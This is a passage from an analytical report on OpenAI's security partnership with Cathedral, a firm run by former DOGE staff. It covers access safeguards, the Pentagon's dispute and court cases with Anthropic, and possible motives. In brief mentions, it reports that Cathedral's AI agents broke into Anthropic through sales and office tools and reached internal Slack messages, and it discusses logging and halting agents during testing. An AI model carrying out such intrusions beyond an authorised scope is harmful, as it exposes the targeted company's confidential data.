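The argument doesn't justify keeping Cathedral out altogether, because each objection depends on what access the firm gets and under what conditions. In February 2025, Judge Jeannette Vargas took a similar approach to DOGE in the states' lawsuit, restricting its team's access to sensitive Treasury data. *Plaintiff States' Memorandum of Law in Partial Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2025) lists vetting, supervision and confused reporting lines among her concerns.

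She later relaxed the ban. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*, she allowed Elez's successor, Ryan Wunderly, access that April, after the Treasury met her conditions on training, vetting and supervision. In May she allowed other DOGE staff access on the same conditions. The government appealed, and her modified order was still in force in late November 2025.

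GAO wrote its checklist for the federal payments bureau, but OpenAI could adapt it because most of it is ordinary good practice for any organisation that gives outsiders access to sensitive systems.

| Safeguard | What happened at the Treasury | What OpenAI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Elez had access before a full background investigation | Completed checks on each named tester |
| Signed rules | He never signed them | A signed scope before anyone logs in |
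| Limited access | He briefly had more access than intended | A second person to compare each account with what OpenAI approved |
| Control of data | The laptop blocked a USB device, but the filter missed the email | OpenAI's own machines, with outgoing transfers blocked |
| Logs | They showed that he had changed nothing | Logs of what both people and AI agents do, kept by OpenAI |
| Departure | Nobody held an exit interview | Signed confirmation that Cathedral has returned or deleted everything |

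Logs matter more for Cathedral than they did at the Treasury, because AI agents can open thousands of files while a supervisor is briefly away. OpenAI would need to be able to stop the agents immediately and to review what they had done.

GAO's list doesn't cover the conflict of interest, so OpenAI would need further terms. Cathedral should have to report every flaw to OpenAI by a fixed deadline, including flaws in other companies' software, and get those companies' consent before testing their products. People who work on the sprint should stay off offensive projects for a time. OpenAI should also ask Elez and Kliger for the explanations missing from the public record, and exclude either one whose answers are poor.

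OpenAI has published none of these terms. The most important is whether Cathedral has any access to the model weights, because no contract can reliably recover weights once they are copied. OpenAI could learn nearly as much by having Cathedral attack a replica of the systems that guard the weights, with worthless files in place of the weights.

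## What contracts and appointments show about ties to the federal government

The partnership's closest link to the federal government is through Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, whose last public-sector job was at the Pentagon while it was breaking with Anthropic. Eight months later, his company agreed to test the defences of OpenAI, which had taken over some of Anthropic's military work. How much this matters depends on what Kliger did in the dispute, of which there is little public evidence.

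### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that pick and attack targets with no person in control. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had written both limits into its contracts and built safeguards into its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also warned that AI could combine scattered public data, such as a person's movements, browsing history and social contacts, into a full picture of anyone's life. Companies sell much of this data legally, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out this kind of surveillance.

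Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, traces the quarrel to early December 2025, the month Kliger joined the Pentagon's DOGE team. Emil Michael, the under secretary who later led the talks, was outraged by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about using Claude to stop a missile attack on the United States.

Most of the later dates come from an appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises:

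- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar wording.
- 26 February: Anthropic refuses.
- 27 February: The talks collapse, and within hours OpenAI announces its own agreement with the Pentagon.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply-chain risk.
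- 4 March: Anthropic receives the notice by email.
- 6 March: The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon announces Kliger's appointment as chief data officer on the same day.

The two sides came fairly close to agreeing on the last day. The Decoder, citing The Atlantic and The New York Times, writes that Hegseth's team was ready that morning to drop phrases such as "as appropriate", which had left loopholes in the Pentagon's promises. By the afternoon, they clearly still disagreed about whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse bulk data on American citizens.

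OpenAI was already working on its agreement by then. The agreement covered the use of OpenAI's models on the department's classified network and included the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said existing law and its own technical controls would prevent the uses Anthropic feared, but this did not satisfy the many users who left ChatGPT that week.

In an article published by KSL as *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts*, Reuters described the result as the administration dropping Anthropic and replacing it with OpenAI. The change was slow. In late March, the military was still using Claude extensively in the war with Iran, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The 180 days ended on 2 September, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) shows that the Pentagon was still moving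 its classified work nine days later.

### Where the court case stands

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ordered the Pentagon to remove one designation. She found "unlawful retaliation" that violated the First Amendment and held that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process before penalizing it, according to CNN's account of the ruling, quoted by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*.

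About four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that military operations could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

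Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Vincent reported on 21 October that 17 former officials from both parties had backed the request.

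The full court had not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. So when OpenAI announced the partnership, Anthropic was still fighting the label and had a reasonable chance of getting it removed.

### What Kliger did in the dispute

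Kliger was on the Pentagon's DOGE team when the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and he became the Pentagon's chief data officer a week later. Describing him as the chief data officer who broke with Anthropic and then went to work with OpenAI gets the order wrong.

The main evidence for his involvement in the legal fight is one sentence by Jeans in Reuters, which says he "was involved in" it, according to multiple people familiar with the matter. Having several sources strengthens the claim, and nobody is known to have denied it. But Jeans gives no details, and "involved in" could describe someone who helped decide the Pentagon's strategy or someone who found documents for its lawyers.

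The only documented trace of Kliger is the 4 March email to Amodei about a possible agreement, on which Michael copied him. Axios describes what appears to be the same email, in which Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close". Hegseth had formally declared Anthropic a risk the day before. The timing is awkward for the Pentagon, because it is hard to see why it would be close to a deal with a supplier it had just judged unsafe. The email is weaker evidence about Kliger, who presumably knew that talks were continuing but could have been copied for many reasons.

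Other people made the known decisions. Hegseth set the terms and made the formal determination, and the court relied largely on a memorandum by Michael for the department's reasons. Michael also pushed for access to commercial data, and the chief information officer signed the removal order.

Kliger's new job would have brought him into the dispute from March, even if he had no strong view of it. The Pentagon said he would be "working directly with America's frontier AI labs", and one of those labs was suing the department. He may have helped find out which offices used Claude and what could replace it, though that is a guess based on the job description.

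The evidence therefore suggests that he played a secondary role, mostly after the break. He left in April, months before either ruling. Nobody has reported that Cathedral used anything he learned at the Pentagon when it tested Anthropic in October. Cathedral's agents got in through commercial sales and office tools, which required no government knowledge.

### Contracts and appointments, 2024 to 2026

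The partnership is between two private companies, and Cathedral's founders had left government before OpenAI announced it, so it is not itself a tie to the federal government. OpenAI has several direct ties to the government, however, and Cathedral has some too.

| Date | Tie | Known connection with Cathedral's founders |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joins OpenAI's board | None |
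| Later in 2024 | OpenAI partners with Anduril, a defence company, on drone threats | None |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI agrees to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network | Kliger was on the Pentagon's DOGE team |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT joins GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal | Kliger had helped to launch the portal |
| September 2026 | OpenAI agrees a discount with the General Services Administration | Luke Farritor had worked there for DOGE |
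| By October 2026 | At least three federal agencies have contracts with Cathedral | Their own company |
| 2 November 2026 | OpenAI appoints Dan Driscoll, the former Army Secretary | Driscoll and Kliger had worked at the Pentagon at the same time |

Most entries in the right-hand column show only a shared workplace, not a network. The Pentagon is one of the largest employers in the world, and DOGE sent staff to so many agencies that almost any federal contract will have some connection to one of those agencies.

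#### OpenAI's agreements

GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models and reached a million users within two months of its launch. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Kliger helped oversee the launch while he was on the DOGE team. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) covers the addition of ChatGPT on 31 August, about four months after Kliger left. Musk's Grok was added the same day, and Google's Gemini was already there, so the portal is poor evidence that the Pentagon favoured OpenAI over its competitors.

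Under OpenAI's September agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), agencies pay no licence fee and half the normal price for usage. OpenAI gives up revenue in the hope that agencies will come to depend on its products, which is a common sales tactic. In August 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for a dollar.

There is no evidence that Farritor had any part in the September agreement, and Cathedral was already raising money by July 2026. The half-price deal does fit with the cost cutting he oversaw at the GSA.

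#### Cathedral's federal contracts

The Washington Post, citing an unnamed Trump administration official, reported that at least three agencies have contracts with Cathedral, and Tangermann repeats the claim. Nobody has published the agencies' names, the sums or the nature of the work, so the contracts could be for large military operations or for a few weeks of testing.

Federal spending records might clarify some of these ties. Most contracts eventually appear in a public database, but the Pentagon's appear about 90 days late and classified work doesn't appear at all. A company founded in 2026 could therefore have federal contracts with little public record of them by November.

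If one of the three agencies is the Pentagon, Kliger's company is selling to the department that employed him until April. Federal law restricts how former officials can lobby their old colleagues on behalf of a new employer, in some cases for life. It doesn't stop them from founding a company that sells to the government, and someone else at Cathedral could handle the sales.

The market for such companies had also just improved. On 9 April, Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and wealthy investors were suddenly calling small AI start-ups in the defence industry. Kliger, who had taken part in the dispute that drove out Anthropic, a large supplier, left the Pentagon that month. By July he had raised money for his own start-up in the market that the dispute had helped to open.

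That sequence deserves more attention than it has had, though there is no sign that he planned it. Cathedral reportedly works on cyber operations, which are not a direct replacement for Claude. The founders could probably have raised money anyway. *One of DOGE's Young Engineers Is Now Running a Defense Tech Startup*, a report on another DOGE alumnus, puts venture investment in defence technology at more than $49.1 billion in 2025, before the break with Anthropic.

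#### The Driscoll appointment

OpenAI announced Driscoll's appointment on the same day as the Cathedral partnership. His title is senior counselor for national security modernization, which is a new role. He will advise OpenAI's leaders and outside partners, with a focus on US allies, and explain to OpenAI's teams what national security institutions need. He has no known role in the security sprint.

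OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary Driscoll is a much clearer tie than the partnership, because he had left the Pentagon only two months earlier. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who called it "a continuation of their trend" of hiring significant officials to strengthen its business with the government. Lee also saw a possible conflict of interest. In office, Driscoll pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, and he now works for a company that sells it commercial software.

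Driscoll also promoted cheap battlefield drones, and DefenseScoop reports that Kliger was involved in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program. The two men may well have met, but a meeting would not show that either helped the other get a role with OpenAI.

### Evidence against a simple political story

If OpenAI only wanted to please the Trump administration, Driscoll would be an odd choice. He left the Pentagon after months of tension with Hegseth, including over promotions and the scale of the department's modernization. Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, and his department buys OpenAI's models. But Constantin notes that Driscoll was a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance, so the appointment could help OpenAI in one part of the administration and annoy another.

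OpenAI also hired Democrats. Chris Lehane, who joined in 2024 to work on policy, had been a lawyer in Bill Clinton's White House. A company that expects to deal with governments for decades has good reason to know people in both parties. OpenAI was also building ties with the national security world before Trump returned to office and DOGE existed. Nakasone joined the board and OpenAI began working with Anduril while Joe Biden was president.

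Anthropic has similar ties. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its employees. In 2025 the company set up a national security advisory council whose members include Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Reuters notes that Anthropic began working with the Pentagon before its competitors and courted national security officials more aggressively.

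OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and its global head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The ordinary explanation for these hires is that both companies are worried about foreign spies, and most people who have spent their careers catching spies learned to do it in government.

Even after the Pentagon blacklisted it, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition and wrote that it had "much more in common" with the department than differences.

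The administration was divided as well. Some officials privately wanted Anthropic's models back for warfare and cyber defence in March, according to Axios. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that by early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was describing Anthropic and Trump as "in tune", while Michael insisted that the company was still a supply-chain risk. If OpenAI had hoped to win favour in November by working with a firm that had embarrassed Anthropic, it could not have been sure of pleasing everyone in Washington.

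### Four readings of the partnership

People could reasonably read the partnership as an ordinary purchase of security services, political positioning, a move against Anthropic, or part of a wider movement of people between government and AI companies. More than one of these readings could be true, since OpenAI might need good testers and also want some of them to have connections in Washington.

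#### Ordinary security buying

The evidence is consistent with OpenAI simply buying security work. It had a real need, because its systems had serious problems in 2026, and Cathedral had shown that it could get into a leading AI company. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was also working with Hacktron, a firm with no reported DOGE connection.

A record showing that OpenAI compared Cathedral with established security firms before choosing it would strongly support this reading, as would a contract with a normal price and a clear scope. Neither is public, but companies rarely publish such documents, so their absence is only weak evidence against it.

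OpenAI didn't have to name its tester, which suggests that it wanted some publicity. But it also named Hacktron, so naming the tester doesn't suggest a political motive.

#### Political positioning

There are no known messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed the connections of Cathedral's founders, no known contacts with officials about the deal, and no known government favour that followed it. One would expect some such evidence if OpenAI had chosen Cathedral partly to please the administration or to gain access through the founders.

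OpenAI didn't mention the founders' government careers in its announcement. This omission is only weak evidence against a political motive, since the relevant officials would have known who Kliger was anyway.

A better objection is that OpenAI already had much of what such a favour might bring. Before it announced the partnership, it had a classified Pentagon agreement, a place on GenAI.mil and a government-wide discount deal. A former Army Secretary can also provide more access to officials than a start-up less than a year old can. OpenAI might still want goodwill on other matters, such as regulation, so this doesn't rule out a political motive.

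The timing was also risky for a company looking for political advantage, and a cautious strategist would probably have waited until the day after the elections. OpenAI announced the partnership the day before elections that could have given Democrats control of the House or the Senate. Jeans had warned in July that Cathedral's ties to the administration could bring scrutiny if that happened.

#### Rivalry with Anthropic

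The case for rivalry is mostly about timing. OpenAI announced the partnership a week after the test of Anthropic became public, and Kliger had taken some part in the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. OpenAI had also been negotiating its own Pentagon deal while Anthropic's talks were failing, so it was willing to profit from its rival's trouble.

That willingness is normal among competitors and doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to punish Anthropic. In the spring, OpenAI said publicly that the Pentagon should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI had a selfish reason to say so, since it could one day be given the same label, but a company set on hurting its rival could have stayed silent.

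This reading would be stronger if there were evidence that OpenAI knew about the test in advance, encouraged it, or asked Cathedral what it had learned about Anthropic. The last would be the most serious, because Cathedral's agents had found ways to reach Slack messages about advanced models. No source reports any of these. If the partnership contract forbids Cathedral to share what it saw at Anthropic, publishing that clause would remove much of the suspicion and do OpenAI little harm.

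Hacktron's case also counts against rivalry as the main motive, because there OpenAI chose to work with a firm that had embarrassed OpenAI itself.

#### A wider revolving door

Evidence of a wider revolving door would include many people moving into jobs where their government experience is useful, at more than one company and under more than one president. Driscoll and Nakasone at OpenAI, Cohen at Anthropic, and both companies' recruits from intelligence work fit this pattern.

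Cathedral's founders went from government to a company that sells to government, which is a revolving door in the usual sense. OpenAI is Cathedral's client or partner. As far as anyone has reported, it employs none of the founders and gets their government experience only through Cathedral.

Critics have made this complaint about DOGE alumni in particular. In July Constantin commented that they were turning government access into venture capital. *One of DOGE's Young Engineers Is Now Running a Defense Tech Startup* quotes Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, who was suspicious of a defence company led by a former DOGE member. He was discussing a different start-up, but Cathedral's quick funding and federal contracts raise the same worry.

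The worry is mainly about Cathedral's dealings with the government, where public money and official favours are at stake. It would also apply to the partnership with OpenAI if Kliger had discussed future work with the company while he was still at the Pentagon, but no source reports that he did. He had probably met people from OpenAI, because his job included dealing with the leading AI laboratories and he held it in the weeks after OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement. The Pentagon's calendars and emails from March and April 2026 could show whether they discussed future work, and a congressional committee or a freedom of information request might obtain them.
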